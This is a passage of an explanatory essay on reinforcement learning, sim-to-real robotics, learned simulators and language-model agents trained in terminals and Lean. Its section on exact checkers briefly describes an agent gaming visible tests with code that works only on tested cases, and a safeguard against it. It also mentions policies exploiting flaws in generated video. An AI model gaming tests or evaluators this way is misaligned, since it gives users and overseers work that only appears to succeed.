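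The policy for turning a block stored more information about mass than the cube policy did. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that this is because mass matters more for tossing, and the block policy tosses its block while the cube policy moves its cube more deliberately. A finer probe, which sorted sizes into eight classes, also found that the memory held only limited information. Within five seconds, the probe's uncertainty fell by about as much as if half the classes had been ruled out, and then it stopped falling.

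The researchers also tested the role of the memory in 10,000 simulated trials. Normally, the hand took about 4 seconds to flip the cube, but about 1.6 seconds longer on the first flip. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through a trial, the next flip was slow again, and then the hand sped back up. When they instead kept the memory and changed the simulated physics, the hand failed more often than after a wipe. This suggests that the memory held information about the old physics, and that wrong information hurt performance more than having none, although a sudden change in mid-grip could cause some failures by itself.

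In these experiments, a model-free agent stored facts about how its environment behaves and used its memory to act. The experiments don't show whether the agent predicts where the cube will go next.

The results on the real hand were more modest. A standard program worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to carry out the 43 turns and flips of a full scramble. With a cube whose built-in sensors measured the angles of its faces, the best policy completed at least half of the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. With cameras alone, it completed half in two trials and never finished. The whole project used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

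### Racing a drone

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built more measurements into their simulator and varied the drone's physics less. Their drone, Swift, raced three human champions around a 75-metre lap with seven gates. It won 15 of 25 races, including most of those against each champion, and set the fastest time by half a second.

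The team wrote the equations of motion for a rigid body with four propellers, and models of the battery and the flight controller. Airflow is hard to calculate from first principles, so they chose the form of its equations and fitted the coefficients to recorded flights. They then used a model-free method to train the policy for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on a workstation.

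Next, they flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while external cameras tracked its true position. From these flights, they built one model of how the drone's own estimate of its position drifts, and another of how its real acceleration differs from the simulated one. They added both to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. They did not randomise the drone's dynamics.

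Kaufmann and colleagues tested the value of these corrections in simulation. With realistic airflow or errors in the position estimate, a policy trained without real data could not finish a lap, even if its training had included random variation. A conventional planner that followed a precomputed path also failed, although it had been the fastest under ideal conditions. Swift's method succeeded in every setting. Only Swift had used real data, so the team made the comparison fairer by giving the other methods the same data on position errors. They improved, but only Swift's method completed the track reliably.

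Swift won partly because of advantages unrelated to understanding flight. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and it had an onboard motion sensor, a map of the track, and separate programs that computed its position. The pilots' cameras, however, delivered four times as many pictures a second. Unlike the human pilots, Swift had not learned to recover from a crash and could fail when the lighting changed.

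### Shaping a plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research that uses a magnetic field to hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a policy to run all 19 control coils of a tokamak in Switzerland. The policy reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the coil voltages 10,000 times a second.

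The simulator consists mostly of known physics, with equations for the currents in the coils and the balance between magnetic force and pressure in the plasma. It does not model how heat and current spread through the plasma, and instead has a few adjustable properties, which the team varied within ranges taken from earlier experiments. They also measured the delays and noise of the sensors and the quirks of the power supplies. They penalised the policy or stopped the simulation in conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable, so that the policy would learn to avoid those conditions. Training ran on 5,000 copies of the simulator at once and usually took one to three days.

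The trained policy then controlled the real plasma without any adjustment. In the basic test, its typical error was about half a per cent in the plasma's current and 0.75 centimetres in its shape, where the team considered 2 centimetres acceptable. In another test, it held two separate plasmas in the machine for the full 200 milliseconds.

Recordings of earlier experiments could not have replaced the equations here, because a new plasma shape has few recordings or none, and collecting them would require a controller that can already produce the shape. Equations that express general laws can still be accurate in such cases, which is an advantage over a model learned from data.

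### Whose knowledge a success reflects

| Machine | What people wrote | What came from the real machine | What the policy can infer from its recent past |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 walking robot | Physics engine, robot model, ranges for friction and load | Nothing | Eight numbers about the ground and the body |
| OpenAI's hand | Physics engine, models of hand and cube | Corrections to the hand model | Cube size and, less reliably, other properties |
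| Swift | Flight equations, models of battery and controller, map of the track | Airflow coefficients, errors in position and acceleration | Almost nothing, because it remembers only its last action |
| Tokamak controller | Equations for plasma and circuits | Sensor and power-supply behaviour, ranges for plasma properties | Nothing, because it has no memory |

When a policy works on a real machine without further training, that is evidence that the simulator was accurate enough for the task. Degrave and colleagues conclude from their result that the plasma equations are accurate enough to train a controller. Swift's races are also evidence that the engineers had identified the simulator errors that mattered. With different propellers, the team would probably have to measure again, because Swift's policy can't work out such a change in flight.

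So the objection that people supplied the understanding is strong for Swift and the tokamak, but writing down the equations wasn't enough to produce a good controller. The conventional drone planner also had equations, and it failed when they were slightly wrong.

The A1 provides the best evidence that a robot can cope with physics nobody put into its simulator. Its training included rough ground but no stairs, sinking sand or tall grass, yet it handled all three. It may have relied on a general ability to regain its balance, without detecting what kind of ground it was on.

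It is harder to tell what the tokamak policy learned, even though it worked on the real machine. The network never receives the plasma's shape, which conventional controllers calculate separately. It still holds the shape to within a centimetre, so its output must depend on the shape in some way. It might compute something like the shape internally or respond directly to patterns in the measurements, and the plasma would behave the same way in both cases.

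### Learned video simulators

Since 2025, roboticists have increasingly replaced parts of hand-built simulators with video models that predict what a robot's camera will see after a series of movements. *WEVO* compares several kinds of practice on the same real robot, using three tasks: putting a bottle in a box, carrying a bottle to a basket on the floor, and lifting a basket with both hands and setting it on a table.

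All the policies first learned to imitate demonstrations from a hand-built simulator. For each task, the researchers then kept 20 recordings of the real robot, half successes and half failures, and used them to adapt a video model already trained on other robot footage. The policy then trained inside the adapted model for 480 attempts per task, while another network estimated its progress from the generated images.

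| How the policy practised after imitation | Bottle to box | Bottle to floor basket | Two-handed lift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further practice | 40% | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| RL in the hand-built simulator | 30% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| RL on the 20 real recordings | 60% | 45% | 40% | 48% |
| RL in the learned video simulator | 85% | 75% | 65% | 75% |

Chen, Lin and colleagues trained each policy once and tested it 20 times per task, so differences of one or two successful attempts mean little. The gap between 10 and 75 per cent is harder to explain by chance. But only the learned simulator used the 20 real recordings, which gave it an advantage. A hand-built simulator corrected with real data, like Swift's, might have done much better.

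Much of the benefit of imagined practice came from collecting new attempts as the policy improved, which a real robot could also do, given enough time and supervision. When the researchers instead generated all 480 imagined attempts in advance, using the starting policy, the average fell from 75 to 58 per cent. The amount of practice also differed, since the policy in the third row had only 20 recordings to reuse and the one in the last row had 480 attempts. The figures therefore do not show that imagined practice is better than real practice.

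The learned simulator also contained a good deal of physics that people had written. A physics engine still computed the movements of the robot's own body, and the video model had trained on 11 hours of simulated walking and play with objects. Without this simulated data, the average was 63 per cent.

Other comparisons mostly agree. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), RL in a learned video simulator beat RL in a software simulator on three of four real-robot tasks. *Physical Canvas* (2026) used a model that predicts touch as well as vision. Training in this model raised one policy's average success on a real robot from 59.1 to 70.8 per cent and another's from 11.2 to 19.1 per cent. The weaker policy still failed completely at two of the four tasks.

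Researchers also use video simulators to test policies without running a robot. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) found a correlation of 0.989 between scores from their simulator and real results. *WorldLine* (2026) reports accuracy on single attempts. Its simulator generated a video of a particular series of actions, and a second model watched the video and judged whether the task had succeeded. These judgements were correct only 74 per cent of the time. The two results are compatible, because errors about single attempts can largely cancel in an average over many.

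A simulator that ranks existing policies correctly may still be unsuitable for training new ones. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a learned simulator may misestimate the performance of a policy that reaches new situations or exploits flaws in the generated video. The policies in *WEVO* avoided this problem at least in part, since their success in the learned simulator and on the real robot rose together.

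### Practice on the hardware itself

A policy trained on the real machine has no sim-to-real gap. Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this approach had worked only in very simple settings, because harder ones required too many samples and unsafe exploration. Roboticists often train a policy on the basic skill in a simulator and do the rest of the training on the real machine.

*Variable Compliance Control for Robotic Peg-in-Hole Assembly* (2020) compared three ways to train a robot arm to insert a peg into a hole. One policy learned only on the real arm, another only in simulation, and a third first in simulation and then on the arm. All three succeeded very often, but the policy trained only in simulation had trouble with real contact forces. The policy trained in both settings did best overall.

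*SPARR* (2026) applies the same division of labour to a wider range of parts. It reports that assembly policies trained in simulation typically succeed on real robots up to about 80 per cent of the time. Its method keeps such a policy and trains a second one on the real robot to add corrections to its movements, aiming for nearly perfect assembly. This partly supports Sutton and Javed's view that no simulator can match the complexity of the world, since the last corrections have to be learned from real parts. But the original policy still learned assembly in a simulator that people wrote.

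## Language-model agents trained in software environments

An agent that works on software can train on real software, whereas a robot's simulator can only approximate the physical world. A coding agent, for example, writes code during training, and a computer runs that code just as it would afterwards. Many of these agents are language models, which are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. RL then trains the model to act. The model writes a command, a program or a step of a proof, other software runs or checks it, and the outcome determines the reward.

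### From commands to rewards

In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The agent reads a task, reasons in writing and issues a command. A program runs the command in a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system, and adds the output to the text the agent reads next. After at most 16 turns, a set of tests checks the result. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

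Their training method, GRPO, has no value function. The agent attempts each task 16 times, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 attempts) / standard deviation of those rewards

If two of the 16 attempts succeed, each has an advantage of about 2.6, and each of the 14 failures has an advantage of about −0.4. Training makes the tokens that the agent wrote in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. This matters because one of the models often succeeded in fewer than 15 per cent of its attempts.

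The terminal's output influences the agent's later commands, but GRPO doesn't train the model to predict that output. DQN likewise learned from the consequences of its actions without having to predict them.

### Exact checkers and approximate websites

Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, is the clearest case of an exact environment. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read, so confidence in it depends on the kernel. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several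 languages because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

A terminal is exact too, since it carries out the command. Tests are exact only for the cases they cover, so a wrong program can pass them. An agent that could read the tests might write code that works only on the tested cases. *Agentic World Models*, Wolfe's overview of this research, describes a project that copied the tests into the container only after the agent had finished.

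Agents are harder to train on websites. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that a web form can seem to go through without showing whether the agent filled in each field correctly. They add that most real-world environments for language agents lack reliable simulators and a standard way to reset them. Developers can build a copy of an online shop or have a second language model play the customer. But real shops redesign their pages and real customers lose patience, so an agent trained this way may face a version of the sim-to-real gap.

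A language model can also simulate the whole environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduces one that predicts what a terminal, a search engine or a phone would return. If an agent runs a Python script that needs too much memory, the model has to predict the crash from the sizes of the arrays and then write the error message. A real Python interpreter would produce the error by running the script.

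Such a simulator can still be good enough to train in. According to Wolfe, agents trained with the simulated search engine did at least as well as those trained with a real one. But agents didn't improve when an ordinary language model simulated the environment. Factual accuracy also remained the specialised simulator's weakest point throughout its training.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat proving a theorem as a one-player game. The state lists what the agent may assume and what it still has to prove. An action is a tactic, a short piece of Lean code that advances the proof. The agent loses 1 point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need three and five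 more tactics, the new state has a value of −5, because only the longest branch counts.

AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion parameters, takes the state as text input and outputs several promising tactics and an estimate of the state's value. Lean computes the result of each tactic, and a tree search uses these results much as AlphaZero's search uses the rules of chess. AlphaProof can save any state and return to it, which gives it the resets that help so much in theory. Because Lean is a "perfectly simulated environment", as Hubert and colleagues put it, AlphaProof can also keep expanding one tree, without committing to a move, until it finds a proof or uses up its budget.

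AlphaProof's network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. RL followed, on about 80 million statements that a language model had translated into Lean from a million problems in ordinary language. The translator was unreliable, getting 60 per cent right at the first attempt on a sample of 50 problems typical of the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a mistranslated problem is still a valid exercise, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them.

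Lean computes the state that each tactic leads to, so no part of AlphaProof has to predict it. People therefore supplied AlphaProof's dynamics, as they did AlphaZero's. AlphaProof had to learn which of the countless possible steps lead to a proof, and it learned this partly from human proofs and partly from its own attempts. By the end of RL, it could solve about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search.

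At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems it attempted, including the hardest in the competition. People translated the problems into Lean, and another language model suggested answers wherever a problem asked for one. For each problem it solved, AlphaProof spent two to three days doing more RL on variants, such as simpler or more general versions.

A later system from the same company makes the specialised training look less essential. AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, together with AlphaProof. The researchers then removed AlphaProof, the network trained on millions of Lean problems, and ran the language model in a loop where Lean checked each attempt and returned its error messages. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math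 problems*, this simpler agent could also prove all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest. This doesn't show that RL was unnecessary, since companies also use RL to train general models.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

It is hard to tell what RL teaches a language model, because the model knows so much before RL begins. The four-room robot starts without knowing what "north" does, while a language model has been trained on manuals, error messages and other people's terminal sessions before it runs its first command. Sutton and Patel disagree about whether such a model understands the world, but it can do useful work. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved 34 per cent of 100 terminal tasks before Shrivastava and colleagues gave it any RL and 55 per cent after RL on reward alone, so only the 21-point gain can be due to their training.

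That difference could mean that the model learned to do new things, or that it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of two tasks. Its pass@1 is 5 per cent, and its pass@64 is 96 per cent. If RL makes it solve the first task every time and the second one never, pass@1 rises to 50 per cent because the model is much more reliable on the first task, but pass@64 falls to 50 per cent because it has lost the ability to solve the second.

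*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern on several mathematics benchmarks. Models trained with RL did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. Similarly, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which researchers started a model's answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, and recovered much of the gain from RL without any training.

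These results fit how the reward works. RL can only reinforce what the model has already done, so a task it never solves provides no reward to learn from.

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Mathematics benchmarks usually check only the final answer, so a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right one through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes a measure that also requires the reasoning to be correct, and concludes that RL does promote correct reasoning.

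*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can produce new abilities by improving old ones. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, it will complete the task about once in 170,000 attempts. If RL on easier tasks raises the rate for each step to 90 per cent, the model will succeed more than a third of the time. The model has only become more reliable at each step, but in any practical test it would appear to have gained a new ability. AlphaProof may benefit in this way from practising on variants of a hard problem.

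The evidence is more limited for agents that use a terminal. Shrivastava and colleagues gave their models five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench-2.0, a difficult public benchmark. Qwen3-8B solved four tasks at least once before RL and eight after RL on reward alone, while Qwen3-14B went from 11 to 12. Five attempts are too few to show whether RL taught the models to solve new tasks, because the original models might have solved the extra tasks in a hundred attempts.

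AlphaProof is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities. An early version of the program couldn't match the final version even with more search, which gives it more chances to find a proof, much as more attempts do for a language model. Whether an agent gains new abilities therefore probably depends on how it is trained. AlphaProof had millions of problems of varying difficulty and, unlike GRPO, a search that could find solutions its network would rarely produce alone.

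### What reward alone teaches about a terminal

Shrivastava and colleagues also measured directly whether RL on reward improves a model's predictions of a command's output. They recorded terminal sessions by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, and calculated the probability each of their own models gave to the output that followed each command. Because Qwen3-32B had chosen the commands, their models couldn't do well just by predicting the results of commands they usually choose themselves.

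RL on reward alone greatly improved the models' success at the tasks but barely changed these predictions. The agents seem to have learned which commands to use without learning much more about what the commands return.

This measure may miss some of what the agent learned, because it averages over every token of output, including file names and byte counts that don't affect the task. Like a value-equivalent model, an agent might learn the few consequences that matter and hardly improve its average. GRPO also trains only the tokens that the agent writes, so the model may have learned something about the terminal that doesn't show when it predicts the terminal's output. A probe of its activations might find such knowledge. The models could also already predict terminals fairly well, so they had less to learn from reward.

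### Training agents to predict the output

The method that gives *ECHO* its name adds prediction to the training objective:

L = L_GRPO + 0.05 × L_env

L_env is the average of −log p over the tokens of the terminal's output, where p is the probability the model gave each token. This loss adds almost no computation because the model already computes these probabilities, and it lets the model learn even from failed attempts. The weight on L_env has to be small. With a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.05, training could collapse, with the model issuing useless commands whose output was easy to predict.

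Predictions improved. For Qwen3-8B, the geometric mean probability of a correct token rose from about 75 to 93 per cent on tasks like those in training, and from 63 to 73 per cent on a less familiar set. The percentage of single attempts that succeeded also rose.

| Starting model | Tasks | Before RL | Reward alone | Reward and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 similar to training | 34.2 | 54.9 | 63.7 |
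| Qwen3-8B | TerminalBench-2.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, after imitating 15,000 expert sessions | 100 similar to training | 38.5 | 63.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, after imitating 15,000 expert sessions | TerminalBench-2.0 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 similar to training | 35.3 | 60.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | TerminalBench-2.0 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 10.8 |

The doubled scores on TerminalBench-2.0 are based on small numbers of successes. For Qwen3-14B, successes rose from 23 to 48 in 445 attempts. The model that had imitated experts gained almost nothing on that benchmark, perhaps because it had already learned from the expert sessions how terminals respond.

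Prediction helped on some tasks even without any reward. Shrivastava and colleagues took a trained agent, switched off the reward and let it keep acting and predicting. Its success rate rose by up to 10 percentage points on tasks that involve writing Python scripts, where error messages often show what to fix next, but fell by 3.9 points on a set of broader system tasks.

Other projects add prediction at different stages of training. CWM, a code model from 2025, had a separate training stage in which it learned from recorded sessions in Python and Docker (a program that runs containers). PaW, the method in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), adds prediction during RL, as ECHO does, but gives it more weight on tasks where most attempts fail. According to Wolfe, agents trained with PaW kept learning on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, while agents trained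 with ordinary GRPO stalled because they almost never earned a reward.

Before any RL, Zhang and colleagues had a model try other actions at each step of expert demonstrations and trained it to predict how the environment responded. They then trained it to imitate the experts. With the same number of training steps, this raised success on WebShop from 41.8 per cent with imitation alone to 60.2 per cent for the smallest of three models. In the seven other environments, the gains were about 1 to 9 points. In the three environments where they continued with RL, the models that had learned to predict also performed better afterwards than those that had only imitated.

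What an agent learns by predicting depends on the environment. Wolfe describes experiments with ECHO's method on Forth, a programming language rare enough that the models had learned little about it in pretraining. Training only on the results of running code worked better than also training on pages from the manual. The agents looked things up more often at first and less often later, which suggests that they had learned some of the language. In a web-search environment, the agents began to overfit after a single pass through the tasks, probably because they were memorising the text of web pages, which may be useful but isn't a rule about what an action does.

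### Whether the predictions have to be right

All these gains could come from the extra training itself, regardless of the content of the agent's predictions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* by training a model on wrong answers.

One experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin. The model was trained with GRPO to predict the game's response to an action. One version was rewarded for predictions close to the true response, a second for predictions close to a real response taken from another moment in the game, and a third at random, by coin toss. No version was rewarded for completing tasks. Each version then played the game with a list of permitted actions provided.

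| What earned reward in training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| Predicting the true response | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Predicting a response from another moment | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Nothing; a coin toss decided | 53% | 30% | 87% |

The model trained on wrong responses predicted far worse than the untrained model, but it solved three times as many tasks with one attempt at each. Even training with the coin toss gained 19 percentage points, compared with 26 for training on true responses. When the researchers removed the list of permitted actions, the model that predicted best solved fewer tasks than the other two trained models.

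A coin toss contains no information about kitchens, so training on coin tosses must have changed how the model used what it already knew. Before this training, the model failed to carry out a valid action in 63 per cent of its steps and often got stuck in loops. Afterwards, it failed in 20 per cent of its steps and almost never got stuck.

These results also complicate the argument about new abilities. Even when the reward carried no information, the share of tasks solved within 64 attempts (pass@64) rose from 56 to 87 per cent, so a rise in pass@k doesn't by itself show that an agent has learned anything about its environment.

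These results don't refute *ECHO*, however. Che and colleagues compared their models with an untrained one, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues compared theirs with models trained with the same RL on task reward. But Shrivastava and colleagues didn't try training on incorrect terminal output, so part of their gain might also have come from something other than accurate prediction.

Other evidence suggests that true feedback matters in some settings. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on its own explanations of why an expert's action was right. Its success on WebShop rose from 47 to 58 per cent when it had seen the outcomes of other actions before writing the explanations, but fell to 25 per cent when it had not. Che and colleagues themselves cite a study of Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later RL.

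An agent may also ignore its own predictions. In one ALFWorld game, a model trained on wrong responses reasoned that the microwave wouldn't heat the apple, considered the stove, then used the microwave anyway and completed the task. Agents trained with ECHO or PaW don't have to predict a command's output before they issue it, so better prediction can help them only by changing the policy during training. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) contrasts them with a web agent that uses predictions to choose its actions. Its world model predicts the result of each candidate action, a value model scores the predictions, and the agent takes the action with the highest-scoring prediction. Because this agent is designed to act on its predictions, as MuZero is, a wrong prediction can directly cause a wrong choice.

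## Whether agents seek to understand their environment

An agent can learn a lot about its environment without trying to. The four-room robot may learn where the doorways are because it passes through them on the way to the dock. To seek understanding, it would have to choose some of its actions for what it might learn from them.

### Sutton's four-part agent

Sutton says that reinforcement learning is about understanding your world, and in September 2025 he described to Patel the kind of agent he means. It has a policy that picks actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that identifies the current situation, and a transition model that predicts what follows from each action. This model covers physics and more abstract knowledge, such as how to travel from California to Edmonton.

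Patel doubted that reward carries enough information to account for everything a person learns in a new job. Sutton answered that the agent's transition model is "not learned from reward." He said the agent acts, sees what happens and corrects the model, so it can learn from everything it senses.

When Patel also asked what the reward would be, Sutton said it was arbitrary, such as winning for a chess player or perhaps nuts for a squirrel. He added that it should also have a component for the agent's increasing understanding of its environment, which was a proposal for building agents rather than a description of existing ones.

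Patel suggested that a language model has the goal of predicting the next token. Sutton disagreed, because predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive. By the same reasoning, an agent that only updates its transition model after each action doesn't have understanding as a goal. It would need the extra component to give it a reason to act differently in order to learn more.

### Patel's objections

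Patel argued that language models already have robust world models, since they could hardly predict so much internet text without them, and that RL could build on that knowledge. Sutton replied that language models predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens. He also said that throughout the history of AI, methods built on human knowledge had always eventually lost to methods that scale with computation.

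Patel pointed out that a language model solving a mathematics problem may notice that its approach is failing and start again. He also mentioned the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thinks mathematics is a special case, because an agent can compute the consequences of a step but has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world. AlphaProof fits this description, since Lean computes the result of every tactic. The disagreement is easier to settle in unfamiliar games, where a model has to discover the rules by acting.

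### The big world hypothesis

In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed explained to Sequoia Capital why they had founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that never stop learning. According to their "big world hypothesis", the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge can therefore only ever roughly approximate the world, and the agent has to keep adjusting that knowledge to the part of the world it is in. Sutton called any simulation of the world "microscopic".

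The interviewer objected that some makers of self-driving cars train mainly in simulation. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build those simulators and to repair them each time real driving exposed a mistake. A hand-built simulator improves only when a person notices a mistake. He said agents should instead learn from "simulators they make themselves", because an agent can use its own experience to correct a model it has learned.

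The racing drone Swift illustrates Javed's point, since engineers had to find and correct its simulator's errors. But simulators that agents learn can be much worse than hand-built ones. The learned models of Pong lost track of the ball, even though each had received fresh data throughout its agent's training.

Sutton also said that the field has no example of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. He allowed that there might be a counterexample, and MuZero is one. Javed narrowed the claim to agents that plan with abstractions they discovered themselves, which is easier to defend. MuZero learns its own hidden states, but each step of its model represents a single move in the game. It has no single step like "fly to Edmonton", which covers thousands of small movements.

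### Three claims in one slogan

"Reinforcement learning is about understanding your world" could mean that RL researchers study how an agent can come to know its world, that RL methods contain a part that learns a model, or, on the strongest reading, that trained agents treat knowledge as a goal.

The claim is largely right about the field's ambitions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that RL could become a general science of intelligent agents, because it considers the whole problem of pursuing goals in an uncertain environment. But they think the field has concentrated on environments and still lacks a standard mathematical model of an agent. They also criticise the habit of treating learning as the search for a solution, after which the agent can stop, whereas Sutton's agent would never stop learning.

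The other two claims depend on how particular agents are built and trained.

| Agent | Source of reward | Part that learns what follows from an action | What makes it try unfamiliar actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Game score | None | Random actions |
| AlphaZero | Result of the game | None; people supplied the rules | Random noise in the search, and random choice among the moves it favours |
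| MuZero | Result or score | Dynamics function, trained to predict reward, value and policy | The same as AlphaZero |
| DreamerV3 | Task reward | World model, trained mainly to predict observations | A small bonus for keeping the policy random |

The claim about algorithms is true of MuZero and DreamerV3 but not of DQN or AlphaZero. DreamerV3 comes closest to Sutton's description. MuZero has all four parts, but its transition model learns from reward.

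None of the four agents fits the claim about trained agents, because none is rewarded for learning about its environment or chooses its random actions in order to learn about it. AlphaZero's search comes closer, since its scoring formula favours moves that the search has examined less. But the search uses this formula to choose which consequences of known rules to compute next, so it can't discover a new rule that way.

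### Whether reward is enough

Sutton has also defended a hypothesis under which agents might not need a special reward for understanding. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their main reason, which Alexander quotes in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, is that an agent that can keep adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward must eventually produce any ability that its environment repeatedly demands. On this view, a squirrel that has to find its nuts again in winter would come to know where it buried them, even if it gets no reward for knowing.

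TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and criticises the paper for repeating assertions instead of giving specific evidence. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) denies that reward maximisation explains knowledge or learning at all. Alexander asks whether any environment would reward an agent for designing RL agents, which people can evidently do. He also doubts that the human world is literally an RL environment, with a definite reward at each moment.

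In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that reward is enough for knowledge and learning, but object to using a single number for it. An agent that has only ever seen its current reward has no basis for adapting if the reward changes greatly, whereas an agent that receives several separate rewards can learn about each, including those that don't matter yet. This argument applies to the robot whose stored action values become useless when someone moves the dock. A transition model would also solve that problem if it covers more than the old reward required.

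Sutton's extra component is also awkward to fit into a single number. Abel and colleagues explain that a reward function can express a set of preferences only if they satisfy five conditions, including that the agent can rank any two outcomes. If a squirrel were rewarded for both nuts and understanding, somebody or something would have to set how much each counts relative to the other.

The hypothesis is most plausible where an agent needs knowledge of its environment to earn high reward. In ordinary Pong, an agent doesn't need to track the ball, because it can earn about as much reward by tracking the opponent's paddle. A defender of the hypothesis can always say that the environment didn't require whatever ability an agent lacks. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute and lends some support to the charge that it is vague.

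### When information pays for itself

An agent that cares only about reward can still have a reason to gather information. Suppose a slot machine has two arms. Arm A always pays 0.6. Arm B has a 40 per cent chance of being an arm that always pays 1, and otherwise it always pays nothing. A pull of B is worth 0.4 on average, so a player with one pull left should choose A.

Now suppose the player has eleven pulls. One pull of B reveals which kind it is, and the player can then use the better arm for the other ten:

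try B, then choose: 0.4 + 10 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 8.0

always A: 11 × 0.6 = 6.6

Trying B first lowers the expected reward on that pull by 0.2 compared with A, but raises it by 0.16 on each of the next ten, a total gain of 1.6. Two later pulls would be enough to make up for the loss. If the player discounts the future steeply, with γ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of later pulls wouldn't be enough, because their total weight is only 1 and the gain is therefore at most 0.16.

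Information has value in this sense only if it could change a later choice. If the better kind of B gave a reward of only 0.55, the player would stay with A whatever the trial showed. The player also has to remember the result for it to affect later choices.

Training won't necessarily produce an agent that makes the informative pull, even when that pull is worthwhile. If an agent trains on one machine whose arms never change, its random tries in training will show which arm is better. The finished policy doesn't need to explore, so it will pull that arm. DQN learns each Atari game this way.

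If every practice run instead uses a new machine, and B is the paying kind in 40 per cent of them, an agent earns the most reward by trying B, remembering what happened and choosing accordingly. An agent with a memory can learn this policy from reward alone. DeepMind's AdA learned to experiment in much this way.

Epoch AI sets up the same trade-off for language models with the game Earthborne Rangers. An agent usually plays ten times and is told that only the last two attempts count, so it can use the earlier ones to explore. Knowledge is useful here only as a means to higher final scores, so the agent has no reason to investigate anything that won't affect them, just as the player has no reason to try arm B on the last pull.

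### Rewards for novelty and surprise

Value of information can't guide an agent that has never found any reward, as MuZero's score of 0 on Montezuma's Revenge illustrates. Researchers therefore often add a bonus to the reward:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

where β sets how much the bonus counts. The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. With a bonus of 1/√N, the robot earns 1 for its first visit to a cell and 0.1 for its hundredth, which makes it move on to new cells.

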